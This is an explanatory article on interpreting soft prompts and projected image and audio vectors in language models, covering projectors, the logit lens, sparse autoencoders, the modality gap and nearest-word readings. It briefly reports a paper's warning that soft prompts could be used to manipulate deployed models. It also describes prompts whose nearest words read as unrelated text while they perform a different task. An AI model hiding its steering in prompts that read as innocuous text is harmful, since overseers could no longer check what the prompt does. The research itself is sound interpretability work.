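# Interpreting soft prompts and projected image and audio embeddings in language models

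## How inputs that are not words enter a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Because it computes on numbers rather than letters, it first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a vector, which is a list of a few thousand numbers from a fixed table. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on vectors, and it works the same wherever a vector came from. Engineers can therefore add vectors that are not in the table, and the network will process them along with the rest. Photographs and recordings often enter a chat assistant this way, as do soft prompts, which are short sequences of input vectors that a computer finds by numerical search to adapt an existing model to a new task.

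Interpretability research tries to explain what the vectors inside a language model encode and how they lead to its output. Most of the common tools came from work on text, and several give their results as words. It is uncertain whether they also work on vectors that never were words, partly because it is easy to confuse three problems that can each occur without the others. A vector may lie far from every entry in the embedding table, a tool may produce no sensible label for it, or the model may be unable to use it.

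### The path of a word

The entries of the table are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, has about 32,000 tokens, and Llama-3-8b has about 128,000. Rarer words are split into pieces, which may not mean anything. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*).

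Write E for the token table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary item and d columns. A token's row is its token embedding, and it is the same row in every sentence. That row becomes the starting value x₀ of a running vector at the token's position, the residual stream. Each layer then adds to it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gives the update as

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention block and mₗ that of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other positions, though only from earlier ones. The MLP works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: at any depth it is the original embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, and all the layers communicate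 through it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U to get one score for every vocabulary item. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network computes a next-token prediction at every position, including those in the middle of the prompt, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that teaches these ideas to non-experts.

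E and U do different jobs. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers. Such a model can only multiply U by E, and the best use of that product is to record which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". So a vector's similarity to a row of E indicates which input it resembles, while a high score under U indicates which output it promotes. Some models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B, use one matrix for both jobs. In these models, the same row can represent the current word in an early layer and the next word in a late one.

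### Words leave the table too

A word's vector stops being a row of E as soon as the first layer adds to it. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tracked word vectors through Gemma-2-2B and looked up the best-matching vocabulary items at each layer. In layers 0 to 6, the match was mostly the input word. In the middle layers, it was often unrecognisable. At the position of "into" in an article about the Fourier transform, for example, the matches included "AnchorStyles" and "lenker". In the last few layers, the match was the next word or something close to it in meaning. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the change from input word to next word came around layer 17, but this varied considerably between tokens. In the Fourier transform article, "musical" stayed recognisable up to layer 20. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at different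 depths.

Feucht and colleagues found that information about tokens is lost faster when a word is split into several of them. They trained classifiers to identify the token at a position in Llama-2-7b, and the tokens near it, from the vector at that position. Accuracy fell sharply within the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or known name, but not at other tokens. They propose that the early layers replace the pieces with one representation of the whole, so that the vector at "Wars" represents *Star Wars*, which has no row in the embedding table. This remains a hypothesis, since they tested only Llama models and had no independent list of units to check against. The drop itself is fairly well supported, since it appeared on both 5,063 factual prompts and about 80,000 words from Wikipedia.

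*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) had already found that a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across sentences. This held in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, all small models by present standards. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) likewise found that nearest-word labels stopped making sense from about layer 8 in the model it examined. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) tracked the whole vocabulary across depth and found a nonlinear drift, which suggests that a late vector is more than a rotated or rescaled copy of the embedding row it began as.

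A soft prompt or an image vector is "outside the vocabulary" at the input, where it doesn't match any token's embedding. Ten layers later, the vectors for ordinary words don't match token embeddings either, and only a measurement at that layer can show whether the network handles words and image vectors alike.

### Soft prompts

An ordinary prompt steers a model with words, and any search for a better one can only try rows of E. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped that restriction. They placed k free vectors in front of the embedded text and let gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains the network itself, choose the numbers. If X is the matrix of embedded input tokens and P a matrix with k rows and d columns, the network receives [P; X], and training raises

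log Pr(Y | [P; X])

where Y is the right answer. The gradient runs back through every layer but changes only P. The model is frozen, in the jargon: its own weights stay as they were.

The largest model tested, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and input vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. The experiments used 100 vectors by default. With T5-XXL's own weights frozen, such prompts matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results.

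The training objective does not reward nearness to the embedding table, so only the starting point favours it. Lester and colleagues tried starting from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the answer labels. The choice made a large difference to accuracy in small models and almost none in T5-XXL. It also matters for interpretation, because a prompt that starts on real words may end near them simply because nothing in training moved it away. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang published in the same year, trains vectors for every layer as well as the input, so anyone reading only the input vectors would miss most of what was learned.

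### Images through a projector

For pictures, the usual starting point is an image encoder, a network that someone has already trained on images. It cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a vector vᵢ. These vectors generally have the wrong length for the language model, and their coordinates mean something else. A second trained component, the projector (also called adapter or connector), maps each one into the language model's input space:

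pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the full input as one sequence, [p₁, …, pₙ, e₁, …, eₘ], where the e's are ordinary token embeddings. The projector can be as simple as a single matrix, as in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the LLaVA models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a two-layer MLP and got better results. Their model, LLaVA-1.5, became a standard model to study.

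*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how the software resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and the encoder divides it into a 24-by-24 grid, so every picture becomes 576 visual tokens. The encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token. The projector widens these vectors to 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports, to 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A picture therefore takes up about as many positions as a page of text, and in the smaller model its tokens contain about 2.4 million numbers.

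*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes LLaVA's input as the projected image patches followed by the text. Tokens cannot attend to later positions, so the vector at a visual token here cannot depend on the user's question at any layer. An interpretability tool applied to that vector can recover information about the image but not about the question.

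A visual token does not always correspond to a single patch. InternVL3.5 starts with a 32 by 32 grid of patches and merges each block of four into one, which leaves 256 tokens. Other models use a Q-Former, an attention module with a fixed number of trainable query vectors. Each query draws on the entire encoder output, so it does not correspond to a particular place in the image. Even in models that keep the grid, the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the label given to a token can describe something that is in the image but not at that token's position.

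Training typically uses pictures with captions. The loss that Krojer and colleagues minimise is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍earlier₎, image)

with the sum running over the caption's tokens. The image positions have no target of their own. The projector learns whatever makes the caption more likely, and no term in the formula asks that pᵢ resemble a word.

Some models, using an architecture called DeepStack, also add visual vectors at layers after the input. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, takes features from three levels of the image encoder, projects them separately, and adds them to the residual stream in the first three layers of the language model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the input or the deeper layers determine the model's answer. They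 recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the altered version to one route and the original to the other, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the deeper layers received the new colour, against 5% when only the input did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, 65–74% of answers changed when only the input received the new colour, and none changed when only the deeper layers did.

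Qwen still uses the deeper route. On a task about the direction of stripes, conflicting features in the deeper layers changed 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the input image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. Researchers who study only the vectors at the input may therefore miss the decisive ones, and that risk depends on the model and the quality of the image.

### Sound, continuous and discrete

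Speech can enter a language model in the same way as images. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the designs. An encoder turns the sound wave into a series of vectors, and an adapter converts them to the language model's width. The adapter usually has to shorten the series too, because a second of speech yields far more vectors than its transcript has tokens. It may pool neighbouring vectors, drop stretches where a speech recogniser finds nothing to transcribe, or use a Q-Former to compress an utterance of any length into a fixed number of vectors. Depending on the method, a vector that reaches the language model may represent a fraction of a second or draw on a whole sentence.

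Other systems first convert speech into discrete symbols. They cluster the encoder's vectors and replace each vector with its cluster's number, so a recording becomes a sequence of symbols from a finite list. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic units, which correspond roughly to speech sounds, from audio codec units, which keep more acoustic detail, including the speaker's identity. Developers can then add these units to a language model's vocabulary. SpeechGPT does this with phonetic units in LLaMA. Each unit gets a new row in the token table, and training sets the row's values.

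A discrete unit is in the vocabulary and has its own row in the embedding table, even though it is not a word. This differs from a projected vector, which has no row and can take any value. Searching the whole table for the entry nearest to a unit's input vector just returns the unit itself, so a researcher who wants a word for it has to search only the original text rows.

### Frozen and retrained language models

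When the language model is frozen, success depends on the projector producing vectors that the model can already use. Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the projector. Their captions averaged 6.0 out of 10 when scored by an automatic judge, compared with 8.5 for a commercial-grade model whose developers had trained every part. Frozen language models can evidently use projected vectors, though not as well as a fully trained model can.

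In most models that people use, the language model is trained along with the projector. *Speculative Decoding Reimagined for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) summarises LLaVA's training as two stages, first the projector alone and then the projector and the language model together. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all the weights on more than two trillion. If a text-based tool works on the image vectors of such a model, the projector may have learned to produce vectors like those of words, or the language model may have adapted to the images, and researchers can't tell which from the result alone. The retraining can also make a tool unreliable if researchers fitted it to the earlier, text-only language model.

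Liu and colleagues discuss InstructBLIP, an earlier model that kept its language model frozen and tuned only a Q-Former. It tended to answer in a word or two even when users asked for detail. They think the visual tokens had to control the length of the reply, much as a trained prefix would, and that the Q-Former was probably too small to make them do so. If they are right, projected vectors can work partly as soft prompts, carrying information about the desired output as well as the content of the picture. A tool that detects only objects would miss the information about the output.

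### The tools and what they borrow from text

Nearest-token reading is the simplest. It compares a vector h with every row e of the token table by cosine similarity,

cos(h, e) = (h · e) / (‖h‖ ‖e‖)

and labels h with the best few matches. The measure depends on direction and ignores length. Some papers call it EmbeddingLens.

The logit lens applies the model's final step early. For a vector hₗ from layer l it computes

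scores = U · norm(hₗ)

and lists the vocabulary items with the highest scores. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) spells out what this omits: the real output applies the same operations to hₗ plus everything that the later layers would still add. A top-ranked word can therefore vanish further up, and information that the model relies on need not surface as a top-ranked word. *MicroLens* (2026) lists two refinements. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the J-lens uses an average derivative from that layer to the top, which its users estimate on web text. Both tie the reading to text more closely still. LatentLens, by contrast, changes the reference vectors and compares h with words inside real sentences.

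A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector apart. Its encoder computes a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W h + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = D f + c. In the classic version, training on a large stock of activations minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity so that only a few features are active at once, which is why the method is called sparse. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds, and researchers usually name the feature after the texts that activate it most.

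A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from h. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses the usual logistic form, with σ squeezing the result into a probability:

P(property | h) = σ(w · h + b)

It needs labelled examples, and a high score shows only that the information is present. The same paper found near-perfect internal representations in a model, but its interventions could not correct the model's errors.

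A steering vector is meant to change behaviour. One common recipe takes the average activation over examples that have a property, m₊, subtracts the average over examples that lack it, m₋, and scales the result to length one:

s = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖,  h′ = h + αs

The number α sets the strength of the push.

Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of a model with a vector from another run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, one placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other placing the Colosseum in Rome. The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one vector copied in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that vector was enough to cause the change in this context. In their demonstration, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the vector at layer 20, but patching that vector in produced "Paris".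 Du and colleagues apply the same logic to visual vectors in their recolouring experiments.

Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, conclude that tools from text models extend to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments, particularly where researchers treat visual and textual inputs alike. It is uncertain whether treating them alike is justified, and if it isn't, each tool fails in a different way.

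| Tool | What it takes from text | How it could fail on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-token reading | The rows of the token table | Some row is always nearest, so even a remote vector gets a label; a shape or a tone of voice may have no row |
| Logit lens | The unembedding matrix, fitted to predicting the next token | Image positions have no next-word target in caption training, so their vectors need not turn into word scores |
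| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of features learned from text activations | Purely visual or acoustic content ends up in the reconstruction error, or activates a feature whose name does not fit |
| Linear probe | The boundary between classes, if the training examples were text | A constant offset between image and word vectors (the modality gap) can put everything on one side; retraining on images cures this but requires new labels |
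| Steering vector | The difference between two averages over text | The direction may mean something else at an image position, or α may be too weak for longer vectors |
| Activation patching | Only the habit of using closely matched prompts | Pictures or recordings that differ in one respect are harder to make, and a transplanted vector may carry traces of its surroundings |

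## Where the vectors lie: distance measurements and the modality gap

The easiest property of an image vector or a soft prompt to measure is its distance from word vectors. Researchers usually find that this distance is large, and many call it a modality gap. But the term comes from work on a different kind of model than a chat assistant, and the usual explanations for the gap depend on how that kind of model is trained.

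### The gap in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns a whole picture or caption into a single vector of length one. Training uses batches of N pictures with their captions. For image vectors xᵢ and caption vectors yᵢ, it minimises

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

averaged with the same formula with images and captions swapped. This is a contrastive loss: it falls when a picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores.

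*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the vectors for 5,000 photographs filled one region and the vectors for their captions another. All the vectors lay on a sphere of radius one, and the averages of the two groups were 0.82 apart. Models trained on video, medical images and amino-acid sequences had similar gaps. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models often still have one.

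Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the encoders before training. A deep network with random weights maps almost any input into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained ResNet, a common image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. In three trained networks the average was still 0.47 to 0.56, whereas unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero. Each random initialisation produces a different cone, so the outputs of two encoders start out apart even if both encoders receive the same data.

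Training then does little to bring the cones together. The fraction in the loss depends only on how the right caption's score compares with the others, so it stays the same if every caption's score for a picture drops by the same amount. Liang and colleagues tested this by moving CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other. The loss rose at CLIP's own temperature of 1/100, but this increase gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. They also trained two models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in one whose text vectors they had first rotated to remove nearly all of the initial gap. The starting cones therefore account for only part of the gap.

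*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the rest of the gap to an information imbalance. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will include. This limits how well matching pairs can align. The loss can still fall if mismatched pairs move apart. Because the loss compares images only with captions, this pushes the image embeddings away from the caption embeddings.

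They tested the idea on pictures of digits with five varying attributes, such as colour and thickness. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes, and training with complete captions closed even a large initial gap. Likewise, models trained on full, real captions from the CC12M dataset had a smaller gap than models trained on halves or quarters of those captions. This also fits the earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues, who trained on ordinary photographs with incomplete captions.

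*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the loss itself and calls it the "contrastive gap", because a gap remained in an idealised setting without the other suggested causes. Schrodi and colleagues repeated that experiment with two identical encoders and the same image on both sides of each pair. The two encoders' average embeddings ended up 0.058 apart. When they randomly cropped one of the two images in half of the pairs, the distance rose to 0.265. So the loss alone can leave a small gap, and missing information makes it much larger. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including the temperature and insufficient training.

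A gap in CLIP does not mean that the model works badly. Liang and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap, and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing it. Across 98 CLIP-like models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance, if anything. They attributed this to other differences between the models, such as size. When they compared only models trained on the same data, a larger gap mostly went with worse performance, though the relation was rarely statistically significant.

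### Separate cones inside a language model

None of these explanations applies directly to a language model with a projector, because the caption loss that trains the projector is not contrastive. Even when the image encoder comes from CLIP, the projector transforms its output and can move it to a different region.

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, measured the separation in Vicuna-v1.5-7B, a frozen open chat model. In one set-up, they trained a separate projector for each dataset of images, videos or sounds. The encoders in the main experiments had never been trained to match text, so contrastive training could not have caused any gap. The other set-up, a variant of LLaVA-1.5, used a single projector for many image tasks. For each example, they separately averaged the vectors at the image or audio positions and those at the text positions, then took the cosine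 between the two averages.

In the residual stream, that cosine was about 0.1 in the first set-up and 0.15 in the second. Text averages were much more similar to one another, so Shukor and Cord describe text and perceptual inputs as occupying different narrow cones. In the first set-up, images, videos and sounds also had low similarity to each other. This does not show that sound has its own region, because each dataset had its own projector, and Liang and colleagues had found that separately initialised networks produce different cones even from identical data.

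Inside the layers, the updates the model computes for images and for words are more alike than the vectors it adds them to. Each block rescales the vectors to a standard size before computing its update. After the attention step, and before the update joins the residual stream, the cosine between the perceptual and text averages was 0.45 in the first set-up and 0.58 in the second.

Shukor and Cord also compared which of the model's weights matter for each kind of input. They ranked the weights by a score that combines a weight's size with the size of the activations it multiplies, and kept the top 50% or 70%. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the set for one image question-answering dataset had an overlap of 0.69 with the set for another, 0.67 with the set for audio captions and 0.65 with the set for plain text. Some overlap is guaranteed, because a weight's size doesn't depend on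 the input. Removing the weights that matter least for one modality and running the model on another is a better test, and it lowered captioning performance only slightly. A frozen model can evidently process vectors from a distant cone with much the same weights it uses for words.

The low cosines also depend on the averaging. When Shukor and Cord compared individual tokens and took the median similarity, the cones were less pronounced. Averaging over many positions cancels much of what distinguishes the tokens and keeps what they share, so the cosine between two averages mainly measures the shared part.

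### Shifted means and different directions

A small example shows how little the shared part may matter. Suppose that four concepts have these vectors, where the first two coordinates encode the concept and the last two encode only the modality:

| Concept | Text vector | Image vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| cat | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |
| car | (−1, 0, 3, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 3) |
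| boat | (0, −1, 3, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 3) |

Every vector has length √10. The dog image and the word "dog" have a dot product of 1, so their cosine is 1/10 = 0.1. The words "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, and "dog" and "car" have a cosine of 0.8. By this measure, the word "dog" is much closer to the word "car" than to the picture of a dog. The average text vector is (0, 0, 3, 0) and the average image vector is (0, 0, 0, 3), and these two averages are at right angles.

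Centring means subtracting each cloud's average from every vector in it. Both dog vectors then become (1, 0, 0, 0), with a cosine of 1, and the other three pairs also match exactly. The two clouds had the same structure and differed only in position.

The nearest word to the dog image was "dog" even before centring, because its cosine of 0.1 was higher than 0 for "cat" and "boat" and −0.1 for "car". A low cosine does not by itself produce a wrong label, but it does make the label fragile. If we add a fifth word, "the", at (0, 0, 3, 0.5), it is unrelated to the pictures but leans slightly towards the image cloud. Its cosine with each of the four images is about 0.16, which makes it the nearest word to all of them. A single vocabulary item can become a hub in this way, appearing as a near neighbour of every image. With "the" included, the text average is (0, 0, 3, 0.1). After centring, the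 dog image has a cosine of 0.995 with "dog" and 0 with "the".

Centring cannot correct a difference in the directions along which images and words vary. Suppose the image cloud also turns by 90 degrees in the first two coordinates, so that the dog image is (0, 1, 0, 3), the cat image is (−1, 0, 0, 3), and so on. The distances among the images and their average stay the same, but after centring, the dog image matches the word "cat" with a cosine of 1. A researcher would need paired examples to learn the rotation that undoes this. Images may also vary only along coordinates in which words do not vary at all, as texture or position in the frame might. The centred cosine between each image and every word would then be zero.

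Shifting one set of vectors so that its average matches the other's can make the two sets seem better matched than they are. If we shift the image vectors in the table to the text average, each image matches its word perfectly, but the dog image also has a cosine of 0.9 with "cat". A shared offset raises the cosine of all pairs, including mismatched ones.

Measurements on CLIP suggest that the image and text clouds differ by more than a shift. For each of a set of object classes, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by similarity, once with image vectors and once with text vectors, and measured the fraction of pairs that appeared in a different order. It was about 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and three sets of ImageNet classes, which is what two unrelated rankings would give on average, and 0.34 on CIFAR-10. They also estimated a direction for each concept, such as "green", from words and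 from images. The two directions had a cosine of 0.39 when the researchers subtracted the text average, and 0.86 when they instead shifted the word vectors by the vector between the two clouds. Accuracy at naming attributes was 19.7% with both methods. The higher cosine may come largely from an offset that both directions then shared.

Centring can still help a tool that has to cover two modalities. Sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP vectors tend to learn separate features for images and text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) address this in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* with a method that includes a separately learned offset for each modality and a training term that favours shared features.

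Sometimes a few coordinates produce most of the shift. In CLIP, Schrodi and colleagues could separate images from captions perfectly using two coordinates. The averages of these coordinates differed greatly between images and captions, while most other coordinates had nearly the same average in both. Setting the two coordinates to zero narrowed the gap but sharply reduced performance, which partly recovered as the researchers removed more coordinates. Cosine similarity is sensitive to such coordinates because large values dominate both the dot product and the vector lengths. Schrodi and colleagues give the example of an image vector whose first entry is 8 and whose other three are below 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.995 with the right caption and 0.975 with a wrong one. Without the first coordinate, these figures fall to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption scores higher.

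### Unequal lengths

The cosine ignores length, but the language model does not, and image vectors are usually much longer than word embeddings. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured average lengths in four open models on 1,000 benchmark examples:

| Model | Image vectors before the projector | Image vectors after the projector | Token embeddings | Ratio after the projector |
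|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The standard deviation of vector lengths can be as large as the average, and in LLaVA-1.5 it was 46 after the projector. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, image vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, and in those built on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B a few had lengths above 100,000. The longest vector in each model had large values across all of its 3,584 to 4,096 coordinates, so removing a few outlying coordinates, as one might in CLIP, would not shorten it to the length of a text vector.

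Straight-line distance is a poor measure of whether an image vector resembles a word. A vector of length 40 that points in exactly the same direction as a word embedding of length 1 is 39 units away from it. Two unrelated word embeddings of length 1 that are at right angles to each other are only 1.4 units apart.

Length also affects how the vector changes from layer to layer. Each block rescales its input before computing an update, so Li and colleagues assume that the update has about the same size C whether the original vector h was long or short. If the update makes an angle φ with h, adding it turns h by an angle θ given by

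tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only 1.4 degrees if it has length 40. Consistent with this, image vectors changed direction more slowly than text vectors in the models examined, and the difference was smaller in models with a smaller mismatch in length. Shukor and Cord had also found that image and audio vectors changed less across layers, and that they grew longer as the projector trained.

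Li and colleagues treat the mismatch in length as a defect. When they added a normalisation layer after the projector in LLaVA-1.5 and trained the model with it, scores rose on image benchmarks and on MMLU, a text-only test. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) shrank the image vectors to a hundredth of their length before they entered the language model. The early layers then changed them about as much as they change word vectors, but the model understood images less well. Fan and colleagues conclude that the extra length is useful because it keeps the vectors almost unaltered through the early layers. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn to work with shorter vectors during training and still perform worse if its vectors are shortened afterwards. Researchers therefore need to account for length when editing a vector, though they can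 ignore it when labelling one.

### From "far away" to "uninterpretable"

The best-known geometric result on soft prompts comes from a workshop paper, *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023), which found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language. The paper warned that comparing soft prompts directly with text may therefore be misleading. It also argued that soft prompts could be used to manipulate deployed models because they can't yet be interpreted. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) still cites the geometric finding to explain why nearest-word labels fail.

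*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* reports cosines of about 0.09 between a soft prompt trained to make a model's answers concise and its best-matching vocabulary items. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the closest of 128,000 random vectors, which is roughly the width and vocabulary size of Llama-3-8b. The comparison is rough, since real embeddings are not random and the figure depends on the model's width. Still, the trained prompt seems hardly closer to its nearest word than a random vector would be, even though it reliably changes the model's behaviour.

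Bailey and colleagues' finding is good evidence against treating a soft prompt as a disguised sentence, but weaker evidence that soft prompts can't be interpreted. That conclusion assumes a vector is readable only if it resembles a row of the embedding table, and the vectors for ordinary words stop resembling those rows after a few layers. The table may also be the wrong reference for images. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image vectors skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when the vectors entered at layer 5, and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. Image vectors may be suited to the middle layers from the start, in which case comparing them with input embeddings would make them look more foreign than they are.

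Some distant vectors are useless. Fan and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens by similarity and found that one large group, about 30% of the total, lay far from the text embeddings. Deleting it raised the average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. A smaller group, whose vectors had cosine similarities above 0.95 between pictures, was also unnecessary. The remaining 60% or so lay closer to the text embeddings and carried the information about the image. The first group is probably useless because its vectors, too, are nearly the same in every picture, rather than because they are far from text. A vector that does not vary with the picture cannot encode anything about it, however close to a word it lies.

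Among their LLaVA variants, Shukor and Cord found that models with a higher cosine similarity between image and text vectors scored better on benchmarks and described fewer objects that were not in the picture. The same was true of successive checkpoints of one model. But training could improve both similarity and performance without either causing the other. One could test this by adding a constant offset to the image vectors of a finished model, much as Liang and colleagues did with CLIP, and seeing whether its answers get worse as the similarity falls.

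## Reading soft prompts through their nearest words

The oldest way to interpret a soft prompt is to find the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to each trained vector. Lester and colleagues tried this on the prompts they had trained for T5. The five tokens nearest to a vector formed a tight cluster of related words. For one vector they were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and for another they were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors drawn from the embedding space did not form such clusters.

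Some of the nearest words fitted the task. Prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" among their nearest tokens, and about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. When a vector started as the embedding of an answer label, that label was often still among its nearest tokens after training. Labels could also appear when the prompt started from random numbers, usually as neighbours of several vectors at once. The random starts are better evidence that training can move vectors towards relevant words, because those vectors did not begin as label embeddings.

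The words made little sense when read in order, though. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest token. Lester and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity or to the model's difficulty in tying information to a position. The clusters may also simply reflect where the vectors started. The words closest to "technology" in the embedding table are variants of it, so a vector that started at "technology" would have had this cluster before any training. Lester and colleagues don't separate the prompts by starting point when they describe the clusters.

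### Prompts that read as something else

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how closely a prompt's nearest words have to match what it does. They trained prompts for one task while holding their nearest words to a text about something else. For a target text with token embeddings t₁, …, t_L, they minimised

task loss + γ · (1/L) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − tᵢ‖²

where the p's are the prompt vectors and γ was 0.01. The second term penalises distance from the target text, and training also started from that text. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For comparison, Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts of the same length from the same starting points without the second term.

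| Task | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy when tied to an unrelated text | Overlap between nearest words and that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

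An overlap of 100 means the nearest words reproduce the text exactly, and at 94, one word typically differs. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as the unconstrained prompts, and its nearest words were a line of C++ code. When a word changed, the new word sometimes fitted the task. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the grades.

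Tying a prompt to a correct description of its task was no better than tying it to an irrelevant text, with an average accuracy loss of about 1.5% in both cases. Very short texts were harder to impose, and the overlap stayed below 60 for texts of four tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this in two steps. Each token is the nearest token to a whole region of vectors, so naming only the token discards the vector's position within that region. The prompt also passes through every layer of the network, which can turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output. They prove the claim about regions, but the claim about depth is an intuition, although the results for larger models fit it.

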